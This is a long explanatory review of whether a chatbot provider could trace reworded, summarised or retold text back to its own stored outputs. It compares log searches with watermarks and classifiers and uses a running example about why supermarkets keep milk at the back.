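The search missed 14% of the halves even when they hadn't been reworded. BM25 must nearly always have ranked the right entry first, since that entry contained every word of the candidate. The misses probably came from the F1 score, which penalizes differences in length and so gives an exact half only 0.67 against the whole. The provider could instead measure what share of the *candidate's* words appear in the entry, which is 100% for an exact half. But this would also raise the scores of texts that didn't come from the provider's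 model, because a long entry contains many words, so it isn't clear how much the provider would gain.

The search did better on texts that joined unaltered halves of two outputs, finding 94.7% of them. These texts were as long as the stored entries, and a match with either source counted as a success.

### Compared with watermarks and classifiers

Some providers already use watermarks, so a provider deciding whether to search its output log will want to know what the search would add. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) describes how Google and Anthropic have deployed watermarks in text on a large scale. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form, and about 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code that accepts watermarks as one way to do so.

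Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran the most useful comparison, though they had a stake in the result because several of them had invented one of the methods tested, a watermark. They had LLaMA, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, write continuations of about 1,000 tokens. They then tested four methods on altered versions of these texts: their watermark, a BM25 search set up as Krishna and colleagues describe, DetectGPT, and RADAR, a classifier trained to withstand paraphrasing.

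In one set of tests, the whole text was reworded with DIPPER at a medium setting or with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The search did at least as well as the watermark against both. GPT-3.5 Turbo cut the texts from 1,000 tokens to about 300 on average, even though the instructions told it to keep the length. The search still found most of these shortened versions, so it can cope with something closer to a summary than a paraphrase. RADAR also did well on the GPT-3.5 Turbo rewordings, while DetectGPT performed poorly throughout.

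When most of a document came from elsewhere, the watermark detected the original output better than both the search and RADAR at false positive rates below 10%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this by inserting one or three passages of the original output into other text, so that the passages made up 25% or 10% of the result. The added text diluted the passages and made the search less effective, and the search eventually did worse as the candidates grew longer.

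A watermark detector can avoid this by looking for the most suspicious stretch of text. For a stretch of n tokens containing G green ones, it calculates

z = (G − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green, a quarter in these tests. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose a document of 1,000 tokens contains a watermarked passage of 100 tokens, 60 of them green, and the remaining 900 tokens have the expected 225 green ones. The whole document has 285 green tokens against an expected 250, for a z-score of 2.6, which is weak evidence. The passage by itself has 60 against an expected 25, for a z-score of 8.1. A version of the detector called WinMax calculates z for every possible stretch and reports the highest. Innocent documents also score higher when the program can choose the best of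 many stretches, so the threshold has to rise, but the method was clearly the best of all when only 10% of the text came from the model.

The comparison favored WinMax, which could examine each stretch of text separately, while the search had to compare entire documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues didn't test a search that splits the candidate into chunks, which would have been the natural counterpart to WinMax. Such a search would probably do much better on a single passage of 250 tokens, but three separate passages of 33 tokens each would be too short for it.

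The test was also biased in the opposite direction, in favor of the search. The watermark was tested on passages surrounded by human writing, but the search was tested on passages surrounded by another machine-written continuation of the same prompt, which was more convenient to produce. That text resembles the stored output, so it would tend to raise the candidate's score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that this was probably "overly generous" to the search. The unsplit search might have lost by more if the passages had been surrounded by human text, as in a student's essay.

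Length helps the two methods in different ways. Suppose rewording has weakened a watermark so much that each token is only slightly more likely than chance to be green, by a factor of 1 + ε. The number of tokens needed to reach a given z-score is then

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ).

With γ = 0.25, a text needs 192 tokens to reach z = 4 if ε is 0.5, and 1,200 if ε is 0.2. A faint watermark can therefore become detectable in a longer text if it runs throughout. A search gains little from more text once it has enough to identify the source. But it doesn't depend on particular words surviving by chance, which is a considerable advantage for shorter passages, where Luan and colleagues found watermarks fragile.

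Krishna and colleagues recommend using the two methods together. The watermark could catch unaltered passages scattered through a long document, and the search could catch complete answers that someone has reworded.

### What newer models change

Repeated automated rewording can make even a search less effective. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* that it can significantly reduce detection rates, often with only a slight loss of text quality.

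*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar texts remain to their originals after a single rewording. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, rewrote eight collections of human texts, ranging from forum answers to academic papers. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the originals and their rewrites, computed with an OpenAI encoder, was between 0.93 and 0.98, depending on the collection and the model's randomness setting. Random pairs of texts averaged between 0.68 and 0.74.

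Encoders differ in the range of scores they produce, so the score for random pairs is less alarming than it may look. Two unrelated texts might score 0.74 with OpenAI's encoder, while that is close to the average P-SP score for two human translations of the same passage.

Huang and colleagues also measured how many words the rewrites kept. They used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The averages ranged from 0.30 for short forum answers to 0.59 for encyclopedia articles. If J is the Jaccard similarity, the F1 score on distinct words is 2J / (1 + J), so these averages correspond to F1 scores of about 0.46 and 0.74. Both are above the roughly 0.4 that DIPPER's heaviest setting aims for. Ordinary rewrite requests apparently leave more shared words than Krishna and colleagues' hardest test did, which is encouraging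 for BM25.

Perrone and Romano found much the same with four open-weight models. The average semantic similarity was 0.949 and the Jaccard similarity 0.587 when a model rewrote its own text, compared with 0.886 and 0.463 when it rewrote a person's. Models evidently change their own prose less than they change people's. Neither study tested one company's model rewriting another's output, which is the most important case for a log search. A student who asks the same chatbot to reword its milk answer doesn't get around the search, because the provider also logs the new version, which matches exactly. She would have to use a different provider or a model on her own computer.

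High similarity also doesn't guarantee a high detection rate. Random pairs are easy to tell from rewrites because they are usually about different things. But the threshold has to exclude innocent texts about the same subject, and these measurements don't include any. A rewrite that scores 0.95 is easy to find if other people's answers to the same question score 0.85, but much harder if they score 0.94.

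Only a repeat of the full experiment with current models could answer that, and few researchers seem to have tried one. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025), a study of the data used to test AI detectors, notes that methods like this need access to the system that generates the text, which outsiders often lack. Researchers can build a small store of outputs themselves. Krishna and colleagues did, but they put the price of a billion ChatGPT outputs at $1 million in 2023 and thought that only a provider could run an experiment on that scale. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes a related competition task on detecting text that language models have reused almost word for word. The task drew few submissions in 2025, but the organisers are running it again.

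The main results therefore come from GPT-3.5 and weaker models, paraphrasers from 2023, and two search tools that were already basic at the time. The results of a modern version of the test are hard to predict. Today's encoders are better at recognising the same meaning in different words, which should help find rewordings that BM25 would miss. But a current model can also follow an instruction to replace every distinctive word it can without changing the meaning, an instruction DIPPER was not given. And if GPT-3.5's Wikipedia continuations were hard to trace because they resembled what people had written, newer models' outputs may be even harder to trace.

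## What happens when a person retells the text in their own words?

An output-log search can probably find most answers that a person has reworded sentence by sentence, but only a small share of answers retold from memory. The evidence is mostly indirect, because Krishna et al. and Kirchenbauer et al. both tested the search on text reworded by machines.

### A ladder of reworking

Suppose the chatbot's stored answer about the milk was: "Supermarkets keep milk at the back because refrigerated lorries unload there. Milk spoils quickly, so staff want the shortest possible trip to the cooler. The popular theory is that shops want customers to walk past everything else first."

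The table shows five versions of the text, each further from the source than the one before. The last version is by the classmate whose father drives a dairy lorry, who never used the chatbot.

| Step | Text | Shared words | Shared points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | Supermarkets keep milk at the back because chilled lorries unload there. Milk spoils fast, so staff want the shortest possible trip to the fridge. The popular theory is that shops want customers to walk past everything else first. | 0.92 | 1.00 |
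| Sentence-by-sentence paraphrase | Shops put milk at the rear since that is where chilled trucks make their deliveries. It goes off fast, so workers need to get it into the fridge without delay. Many people believe the real aim is to make shoppers pass all the other shelves. | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Summary from notes | Milk sits at the back for practical reasons, because cold deliveries arrive there. | 0.24 | 0.58 |
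| Retelling from memory | My uncle swears they hide the milk so you'll buy biscuits on the way, but I think he's forgetting about the lorries. | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Retelling of a retelling | My sister and my uncle argued about supermarkets all evening. He thinks everything in them is a trick, and she blames the delivery drivers. | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| The classmate's own text | My dad drives a dairy lorry, and he unloads milk at the back of the shop because the cooler is there. | 0.34 | 0.41 |

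"Shared words" is the word-level F1 score that Krishna and colleagues used with BM25. "Shared points" comes from a simple model of an encoder. The stored answer makes three points: lorries unload at the back, milk spoils quickly, and people suspect a sales trick. The model gives each point its own arrow, at right angles to all the others, and adds the arrows up to get the text's embedding. If the source has n points, and a new version keeps k of them and adds m of its own, the cosine similarity is

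k / √(n(k + m)) = √( k/n × k/(k + m) ).

The score therefore depends equally on how much of the source the new version keeps and how much of the new version comes from the source. The student's retelling keeps two of the three points and adds two others (the uncle and the biscuits), which gives √(2/3 × 1/2), or 0.58. Additions lower the score less in this model than in the earlier dilution formula, which treats all the unrelated material as one subject.

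The light edit loses three words, including the rare "refrigerated", and adds none. The paraphrase loses most of the wording but keeps every point in its original order. A real encoder would score it a little below 1, because "goes off fast" and "spoils quickly" have slightly different embeddings. The summary drops two of the three points but keeps "milk" and "back", the sort of words people write in notes.

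The retelling from memory puts the popular theory first and makes the uncle the main character. Adding up arrows ignores order, so only the uncle, the biscuits and the missing point about spoilage lower the score. The version the student's brother passes on no longer mentions the milk.

The classmate's text shares more words with the stored answer than four of the five versions derived from that answer do. A word search therefore couldn't report the student's retelling without also reporting the classmate's text. An encoder would have a better chance of separating the two, because the classmate's text shares fewer points with the stored answer than every version except the brother's. All these texts are too short for a reliable search, and the scores only illustrate the pattern.

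### Rewording with the text in view

Different English translations of the same novel are a good measure of careful human rewording. They average 0.76 on P-SP, the encoder that Krishna and colleagues used. Each translator has to convey every sentence, as a careful paraphraser would, but starts from a foreign text and so has no English wording to keep. Someone rewording an English answer would probably keep more of its wording and score higher, unless they were trying to hide where it came from.

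Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 experienced writers, all graduate students, to reword watermarked text so that the watermark was removed. Each writer got a different set of answers to questions from the Reddit forum that Krishna and colleagues had used. Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, had written the answers with a strong watermark. The writers had to keep the length and meaning, and the best could win one of three $100 gift certificates.

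The human writers' rewordings scored far above 0.7 on P-SP, the level that the encoder's makers associate with an expert paraphrase. They also weakened the watermark more than DIPPER or GPT-3.5 Turbo did, although on average it still became detectable after about 800 tokens. Two writers changed so little that about 250 tokens were enough, while one reworded the text so thoroughly that the amount submitted was too little for a clear result.

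A watermark like this one survives mainly where neighbouring words stay together, so the writers presumably broke up more original phrases than the machines did. They may also have replaced more words, which would make BM25 less effective. An encoder might hardly be affected, given the high P-SP scores.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues never ran the log search on these human versions, but their choice of questions suggests that some would have been hard to separate from innocent answers. They selected 60 of 2,758 questions, partly by requiring Vicuna's answer to score above 0.6 on P-SP against the answer a person had given on Reddit. This requirement was meant to select good machine answers, but it also means that somebody who had never seen Vicuna's answer could score above 0.6 by answering the same question well. A threshold that excludes nearly all such answers might have to be well above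 0.7, which would also exclude some of the disguised copies.

Tests of the search on human retellings are also hard to find elsewhere. The best substitutes are studies that matched loose accounts to their sources for other purposes.

### Alluding to a source

People often mention a scientific finding on social media without linking to the paper or naming it. In 2025, the fact-checking competition CheckThat! asked teams to find the papers behind such posts. The organisers collected 15,967 pairs of posts and studies, taking the studies from a collection of COVID-19 research, according to *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025). *Deep Retrieval at CheckThat! 2025* (Sager, Kamaraj and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came third out of 31 teams, about two points behind the winner.

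The test had 1,446 posts and 7,718 papers, each represented by its title and abstract. This is how often each method ranked the right paper first:

| Method | Right paper ranked first |
|---|---|
| BM25, organisers' version | 38% |
| BM25 with better text preparation | 46% |
| Modern encoder | 47% |
| The same encoder, trained on the task | 50% |
| BM25 and encoder combined, then re-ranked by a language model | 60% |

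The trained encoder ranked the right paper in its top 100 for 89% of the posts, so a better re-ranker could correct most of its failures.

This task resembles the summary from notes, because a post picks out one or two findings, restates them informally and often adds an opinion. The competing papers are all on related subjects, which makes the test more realistic than a search through a random collection. But 7,718 papers is tiny compared with an output log. Every post in the test also has a matching paper, while an output-log search has to reject texts with no source in the log. With a threshold strict enough for a 1% false positive rate, the detection rate of an output-log search will probably be well below 60%.

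Better models have helped since then. In *Scientific Claim-Source Retrieval Revisited*, Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on the 2026 version of the task, with 4,993 posts and 10,000 papers. They report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score given for each post: 1 if the right paper comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on down to 1/5, and 0 below that. On English posts, BM25 averaged 0.42 and the best encoder 0.65. The score rose to 0.78 after two rounds of re-ranking, the second by Kimi K2.6, a large language model that compared the details of the claim with each of the top ten papers.

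They also tried re-ranking the papers by how many of the names, numbers and technical terms in a post appeared in each paper, but this lowered the average score with every model they used. Such terms account for much of BM25's success on machine-reworded text, but they seem to be less reliable in a loose human account, perhaps because people replace precise terms with vaguer ones, or because many papers on one subject contain the same terms.

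Schreieder and colleagues also tested retellings in another language. BM25 scored only 0.08 on German posts and 0.07 on French ones, because the papers were in English. After a model translated the posts into English, the scores rose to 0.25 and 0.39. The best encoder scored 0.49 and 0.62 without translation. A plain word search would therefore miss a student who asks the chatbot in English and writes her essay in French, but an embedding search might find her.

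### Searching from a vague memory

Some people remember a film or a landmark but can't name it. The TREC tip-of-the-tongue track, a yearly competition for search systems, tests whether a program can work out what they mean. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest results. Teams had to match each of 622 descriptions to the right article among 6.4 million on Wikipedia. 172 descriptions came from a website where people ask about half-remembered films. Another 150 came from assessors who recognised a picture of a film, celebrity or landmark but couldn't recall the name. Language models wrote the remaining 300 to imitate such requests.

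In one of the real requests, somebody remembers a black-and-white, Charlie Chaplin-style film in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle. The film is *Another Fine Mess*, with Laurel and Hardy. The mention of Chaplin is misleading, but a word search gives it a lot of weight because the name is rare. People also mention where they were at the time, what they have already tried and how unsure they are, none of which appears in the article.

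The better of the organisers' two BM25 searches had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.11 and found the right article in its top 1,000 results for only 49% of requests. Their embedding search did worse, at 0.016 and 27%. The best team reached 0.63 and 91%, so even these descriptions contain enough information to identify most articles.

Length doesn't solve the problem. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) reports that requests about forgotten books in a similar collection average 156 words. That is much more than the 50 tokens at which the log search becomes usable for machine rewording, but many of the words describe the reader's circumstances or minor details of the book.

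The track is harder than a log search in two ways. The people searching have by definition forgotten the most useful word, whereas a student who writes about milk will normally mention milk. They are also describing a film or place they have seen, while the search looks for an encyclopedia article they may never have read. On the other hand, the best systems may have had help that no log search could get. Many teams used language models, which can recognise a famous film because their training data described it. No model can recognise billions of private chatbot answers in this way. For a log search, the basic BM25 and embedding scores may therefore be a better guide than the winning 0.63.

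### Retelling from memory

*Statistical Mechanics of Semantic Compression* (2025) summarises experiments in which, over days to months, people forgot a text's wording much faster than its meaning. People also shorten stories when they retell them.

*Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023) examines which parts of a story people recall when they retell it. The researchers computed an embedding for each clause and measured its similarity to the embedding of the whole story. For most of the stories, people were more likely to recall the clauses with the highest similarity. The correlation between similarity and recall was 0.58 for one story of 32 clauses and tended to be lower for longer stories.

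The parts that people remember are close to the source's overall embedding, so a short retelling should score better in a log search than its length suggests. But other answers to the same question are likely to contain those parts too. For example, many explanations of where shops keep milk will mention deliveries. People tend to forget side remarks, which would better distinguish one answer from the rest.

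There is direct evidence that encoders can match spoken recall to a story. In *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) had 20 young adults read three passages of about 1,500 words each from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime* and retell each one aloud after reading it. GPT-4 divided the passages and the transcripts into events, and four encoders turned each event into an embedding. For every event in a passage, the researchers took the best match in the retelling.

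With all four encoders, the retellings on average matched the right passage better than the other two. The scores also correlated moderately (0.52 to 0.64) with human ratings of how much of the gist each person had recalled. Matching event by event seems a sensible approach for a log search too, because one missing event doesn't affect the scores of the others.

However, this was about as easy as a memory test can be. Participants spoke immediately after reading and were told to include every detail they could. Each retelling had only three possible sources, and Panela and colleagues compared average scores instead of counting how often an individual retelling would pass a strict threshold. The right passage could outscore two others by a wide margin and still score lower than some of the thousands of similar texts in a real log.

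Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026) followed people for longer in *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*. In their first study, 55 people listened to a 378-word nonsense story about a psychic called Sophia and wrote down what they remembered, then did so again on each of the next four days. The researchers scored how similar two versions were by multiplying the share of sentences with a counterpart in the other version by a measure of how well the order matched. A perfect copy scores 1, but these scores aren't comparable with cosine similarity.

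The first retelling had a similarity of 0.39 to the original, and the fifth had 0.29. From the second day on, each retelling had a similarity of about 0.7 to the next. Most of the similarity to the original was lost in the first retelling, when people settled on their own version, which they changed little afterwards. If the same is true of essays, it may not matter much whether a student writes hers one day or five days after reading the answer. But the participants practised daily, which students don't, so she might forget more before writing.

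In a second study, people read and retold a 758-word story, modelled on *Cinderella*, about a girl who wins a science fair. Retellings by people who read the coherent version stayed much closer to their source than those by people who read the sentences in random order. The second group put the events back into a sensible order, so their retellings resembled the coherent version, which they had never seen, more than the scrambled one they had read.

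Memory seems to pull a text towards what the reader already expected, which makes its source harder to find by searching. Two students who read different answers about supermarkets may remember them in the same familiar form, and somebody who read neither might write something close to it. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir tested stories, and people may remember explanations differently. An explanation has fewer events to put in order, but readers probably have expectations about it too.

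### Retelling somebody else's retelling

Changes accumulate quickly when a text passes from person to person. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. They started with 116 short stories, mostly of 120 to 160 words. One person read each story and retold it on the next page, a second person retold that version, and a third retold the second person's version. The researchers had ChatGPT repeat the process with the same instructions, using a separate account for each step so that it had no access to the earlier versions.

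In each human retelling, 55% to 60% of the concepts were new. The researchers used a dictionary database that groups synonyms, so replacing "ill" with "sick" shouldn't count as a new concept. ChatGPT shortened a story sharply in its first retelling and changed it little in later ones.

If 40% to 45% of the concepts in each human retelling come from the version before it, and the original concepts disappear at the same rate as the rest, then 16% to 20% of the concepts in the second retelling come from the original story, and 6% to 9% of those in the third. The true figures may be higher, because central concepts should survive longer than average.

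The simple model from the ladder shows how this affects an embedding. If the first retelling is half as long as the story and 42% of its concepts come from the story, it keeps 21% of the story's concepts, and the similarity is √(0.21 × 0.42), or 0.30. A real encoder would give a higher score, because most of the invented concepts stay near the subject. But it would also give a higher score to an unrelated person's text on that subject, so the extra similarity wouldn't make the source much easier to find.

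One of the stories is about a lonely older man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild. He keeps trying to talk politics with the neighbours, who make excuses. In the third human retelling, a wife is caring for a sick husband and an ill grandson, and she prefers to be with the grandson because she and her husband fight over politics. This version leaves out the neighbours and the loneliness. Its F1 score against the original is 0.23. Apart from grammatical words like "is" and "the", the two share only "wife", "husband", "town", "politics" and "time". ChatGPT's third version still has the lonely man looking out of the window, and scores 0.35.

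Independent readers rated the human retellings about as happy or as sad as the originals, despite all the new material. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* reports something similar for surprise, which people passed on accurately even when the facts changed. An encoder may pick up some of the mood, but thousands of stored outputs could be equally sad, so mood would hardly help to identify the right one.

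Chains of AI models lose information more slowly than chains of people. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes chains in which models passed on a text containing 26 pieces of information. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 pieces were left, and most of the others had disappeared in the first 20 steps. The main events tended to survive, while evidence and expressions of doubt were lost early. The text became much shorter, but its similarity to the original fell only moderately.

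Even so, repeated machine rewording can defeat a log search. Ghosal and colleagues cite a result that five rounds of rewording can lower the search's detection rate by 75% for texts of a given length. Two or three people who invent half of what they retell can presumably do the same in fewer rounds, since the machines try to preserve the content.

### Where the search probably stops working

No experiment covers the whole ladder, so any detection rates for it have to be guesses. These assume a false positive rate of 1%, a modern encoder, a language model to re-rank the results, and a candidate text of at least 100 words that the person based on a single stored answer:

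| Step | Plausible detection rate |
|---|---|
| Light edit | over 95% |
| Sentence-by-sentence paraphrase | 60% to 90% |
| Summary from notes | 20% to 50% |
| Retelling from memory | 5% to 20% |
| Retelling of a retelling | 1% to 5% |

The figure for paraphrases is lower than the roughly 96% that BM25 achieved on DIPPER's rewordings of answers, because the 14 writers seem to have changed the wording more than DIPPER did. On factual subjects even 60% may be too optimistic, because the search missed many of GPT-3.5's reworded Wikipedia continuations. The figure for summaries starts from the 60% of posts for which Sager and colleagues ranked the right paper first. Searching a log is harder, because a log is far larger than their collection and the search needs a threshold, but re-rankers have improved since then.

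The estimate for retellings from memory is the least certain. BM25's results on the tip-of-the-tongue requests suggest a figure near the bottom of the range, but the findings of Panela and colleagues suggest it could be higher, at least for long and detailed retellings. However far a retelling departs from the original wording, the rate can't fall much below 1%, because that is the false positive rate.

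A retelling could be much easier to find if it keeps an unusual detail. Suppose the chatbot had invented a rule that milk may travel no more than 11 metres from the lorry to the cooler. If the student's essay repeated the 11 metres, BM25 would give the number a lot of weight, and a re-ranker would probably rank the match highly too. But she would have to remember the number, and people tend to leave out stray numbers when they retell something.

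## Can a search match the idea instead of the passage?

A search can match ideas, but only after someone decides how much detail two texts must share to count as having the same idea. A similarity score doesn't replace that decision, because it measures how much two texts have in common overall, and they can have a lot in common without making the same point.

The first sentence of the stored milk answer is "Supermarkets keep milk at the back because refrigerated lorries unload there." "Supermarkets keep milk at the back because customers then buy more" is a rival claim, but it shares 7 of its 11 words with the stored sentence, for an F1 score of 0.64. "Hospital kitchens are on the ground floor since food vans stop outside" has the same reasoning about a different building, but it shares only the word "the" with the stored sentence and scores 0.09.

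Encoders handle synonyms better but have related problems. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) describes searches for arguments that support or attack a given claim. The main difficulty is rejecting arguments that address the claim but take the wrong side, because they share so many words with the claim.

The hospital sentence should count as a match if the teacher is searching for the idea that people arrange buildings around deliveries, but not if the teacher is searching for an idea about milk.

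### One idea at four levels of detail

Suppose a log contains these seven answers:

- A: the milk answer
- B: shops keep milk at the back because the cold room is next to the loading bay, where the milk arrives
- C: the in-store bakery is against an outside wall because the ovens need a chimney
- D: bags of compost are by the door because staff don't want to carry them far
- E: manhole covers are round so that they can't fall into the hole
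- F: aeroplane windows have rounded corners because square ones would crack
- G: shops keep milk at the back to make customers walk past everything else

| Level | The idea | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Full argument | Supermarkets keep milk at the back because refrigerated lorries unload there and milk spoils quickly, though many people suspect a sales trick. | A |
| Claim | Supermarkets keep milk at the back because it arrives there. | A, B |
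| General pattern | A shop puts something where it suits deliveries, equipment or staff. | A, B, C, D |
| Theme | An ordinary thing has a practical explanation. | A to F, perhaps G |

Each statement follows from the one above it, so an answer that fits a detailed version also fits the vaguer ones, and the number of matches never falls as the idea gets vaguer. People also become less likely to agree on what fits. For example, G clearly doesn't fit the first three levels, but selling more biscuits is arguably a practical reason too.

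*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in 11,566 computer science papers from 2026. One language model summarised each paper's abstract under headings such as problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another compared each summary with those of the five most similar papers in the same research area. Depending on the area, 19% to 28% of papers addressed the same problem as at least one of the five, and 29% to 43% had the same motivation. Only 4% to 7% had the same approach, and 3% to 7% the same research plan.

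Zhong and colleagues therefore give rarer kinds of match more weight, using −log₂ p, where p is the share of papers with that kind of match. In one area, 28.3% of papers matched on the problem, which gives a weight of 1.8, and 4.0% matched on the approach, which gives a weight of 4.6. A log search could weight its matches in the same way. The percentages would probably be higher in a chatbot's log, because people asking everyday questions don't try to avoid repeating each other as researchers do.

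### Splitting texts into claims

*Dense X Retrieval* (2023) proposes searching by *proposition*, a statement that expresses a single piece of meaning and makes sense on its own. For example, "Refrigerated lorries unload there" would become "Refrigerated lorries unload at the back of supermarkets." A provider would have a model split every output and the candidate text into propositions, then search with them as it would with chunks. Automatic splitting is fairly reliable. In *MixGR* (2024), people who checked one program's work on scientific texts judged 96.3% of the split queries and 94.7% of the split documents correct.

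Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, built a claim-matching system called ClaimNov to check whether research proposals repeat earlier work. It has four steps:

1. A small language model extracts one to four claims from the proposal and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result.
2. The program finds the most similar claims with the same label in earlier papers, usually ten or more.
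3. The small model rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one.
4. A stronger model reads the ratings and decides whether the proposal is new.

To test ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise 95 recent papers as new proposals in four ways. The mildest changed only the voice, and the most thorough restructured the whole paper from a different theoretical starting point. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguises and identified the right source for 366. It also rejected 6 of the 400 proposals that were new relative to the earlier papers (1.5%).

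This is the best result for any method in this section, but each disguised proposal had at most 20 possible sources. A search of a log would have to find the right claim among billions.

ClaimNov's scoring would also need to change. It combines the ratings for each claim into

a = Σ 0.5^(i−1) eᵢ / Σ 0.5^(i−1),

where e₁ is the highest rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, e₂ the next highest, and so on. If one of ten earlier claims covers the new one completely and the other nine are unrelated, a is 0.50. If all ten cover it completely, a is 1. That makes sense for judging novelty, since an idea in ten papers is less new than an idea in one. But a teacher looking for a source learns less from ten equally good matches than from one. A log search should use the best match and report how many others come close.

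The typical error is to match a claim that appears in a huge number of stored outputs, such as "Milk spoils quickly." Splitting a text into claims also loses the argument that connects them, and in the milk answer the "because" that links the claims is most of the idea. The method can also miss a claim that the writer only implies. For example, the student's "I think he's forgetting about the lorries" implies where the lorries unload but doesn't state it.

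A simpler version works in larger collections. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find the sources of 200 articles among 100,000 candidates. Language models had written each article by merging two to four scientific articles. The best team searched for every sentence separately, with both BM25 and an encoder, and added up the results. On average, it found 85% of an article's sources in its top 10 results and 96% in its top 100.

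Single sentences worked better than longer passages, although Krishna and colleagues had found such short fragments unreliable. This is probably because an article has many sentences, and the correct matches point to the same few sources while the wrong ones are spread across many. A student's five-sentence paragraph offers much less evidence. The organisers also chose merged articles that still had recoverable traces of their sources.

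### Matching abstract descriptions

Another approach matches a text with a short description of what happens in it. In *Description-Based Text Similarity* (2023), Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-3 write five valid and five misleading descriptions for each of about 166,000 Wikipedia sentences. They then contrastively trained one encoder for sentences and another for descriptions.

They tested the encoders with 201 descriptions and 9.55 million other sentences. Crowdworkers judged that an average of 3.89 of the top five results fitted the description, compared with 2.2 for the best ordinary encoder. In a harder test with deliberately misleading sentences, the top result was right for 85.4% of descriptions, compared with 73.6%. The typical error was to overlook a detail, as when a search for the debut novel of a French author returned French novels that weren't debuts.

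A provider could store a description of every output, but that would be expensive. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) spent about $66,400 to turn a million web documents into outlines, or 6.6 cents each. At that price, outlining a month of ChatGPT replies, estimated earlier at 134 billion, would cost almost $9 billion. Chat replies are shorter than those documents, and a provider pays less to run its own models, but even a tenth of that sum would be almost $900 million. With encoders like those of Ravfogel and colleagues, the provider only needs to describe the candidate text and can leave the stored outputs as they are.

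Another problem is that a good description search returns many texts that fit. For 99 of the 201 descriptions, all of the top five results fit. That is ideal for a historian looking for surprise captures during a battle, but a teacher looking for a single source would have five possible ones and no way to choose between them.

Still, Rajendhran and colleagues found good evidence that an outline can preserve what a human writer takes from an AI text. Computer science students and staff wrote 50 stories from the outlines of AI-written ones, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens, which classifies outlines, labelled 68% of the new stories as having AI ideas, while Pangram flagged 8%. Given the full stories instead of their outlines, IdeaLens flagged 6%.

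IdeaLens detects ideas that are typical of AI writing. It doesn't search logs or identify the source, so the 68% isn't a detection rate for a log search. Researchers could measure that rate by hiding the 50 original outlines among thousands of others and searching for them. The writers had added events or fantasy details to many of the stories that IdeaLens missed, and such additions would probably hinder a log search too. The writers also worked from the outline, which made the test easier than if they had retold the story from memory.

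### Encoders for stories and arguments

Some encoders are meant to recognise the same plot with different characters and settings. Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, ran a competition to test this. Each question had a plot summary and two others, and the program had to pick the one with the more similar story. In an example from the instructions, a woman loses her purse and a stranger returns it. The better match is a man who loses his engagement ring while swimming and gets it back from a stranger, not a man who loses his backpack and finds it himself. These are the results on 400 questions:

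| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Shared words | 56% |
| story-emb, an encoder trained on stories | 63% |
| e5, the general encoder it is based on | 67% |
| Best system using embeddings | 72% |
| Best system using a language model as judge | 78% |

The organisers had used story-emb to select difficult questions, so its lower score is not fair evidence that training on stories made the encoder worse. They also kept only questions on which two language models disagreed, so all the scores are lower than they would be for ordinary stories. The best embedding system combined the abstract descriptions of the previous method with a general encoder, first extracting a description of the course of events and then encoding it.

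Even 72% is low for a search. A system that picks the right story over one rival 72% of the time would rank it above ten equally difficult rivals only 4% of the time if its errors were independent. The true figure should be higher because the errors wouldn't be independent, but a log contains far more than ten rivals.

Genre is a likely source of errors. Systems that matched stories better also tended to put stories of the same genre close together (correlation 0.67). In a log full of detective stories, this tendency would produce many near matches.

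Encoders for arguments can go wrong in a similar way. In an example from *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026), two arguments from different fields get a high score only because both involve necessity. The paper proposes a measure that compares syntax as well as meaning and guarantees that different arguments get different embeddings. A log search needs two versions of the same argument to get similar embeddings, which that guarantee doesn't ensure.

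### Having a model judge the candidates

A language model that re-ranks the top results can also judge whether each one shares an idea with the candidate text. Zhong and colleagues told their judge to consider each heading separately, ignore wording and level of detail, and not count a shared topic or general technique as a match. On 40 pairs of summaries, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 87.5% of the time on the problem and on the approach, 72.5% on the research plan, and 70% on the motivation.

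About half of those pairs were matches, whereas nearly all the pairs in a log search would be non-matches. Even a slight tendency to label pairs as matches would then produce many false positives, and models seem to have that tendency. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), all the judges that graded research plans made more false positives than false negatives.

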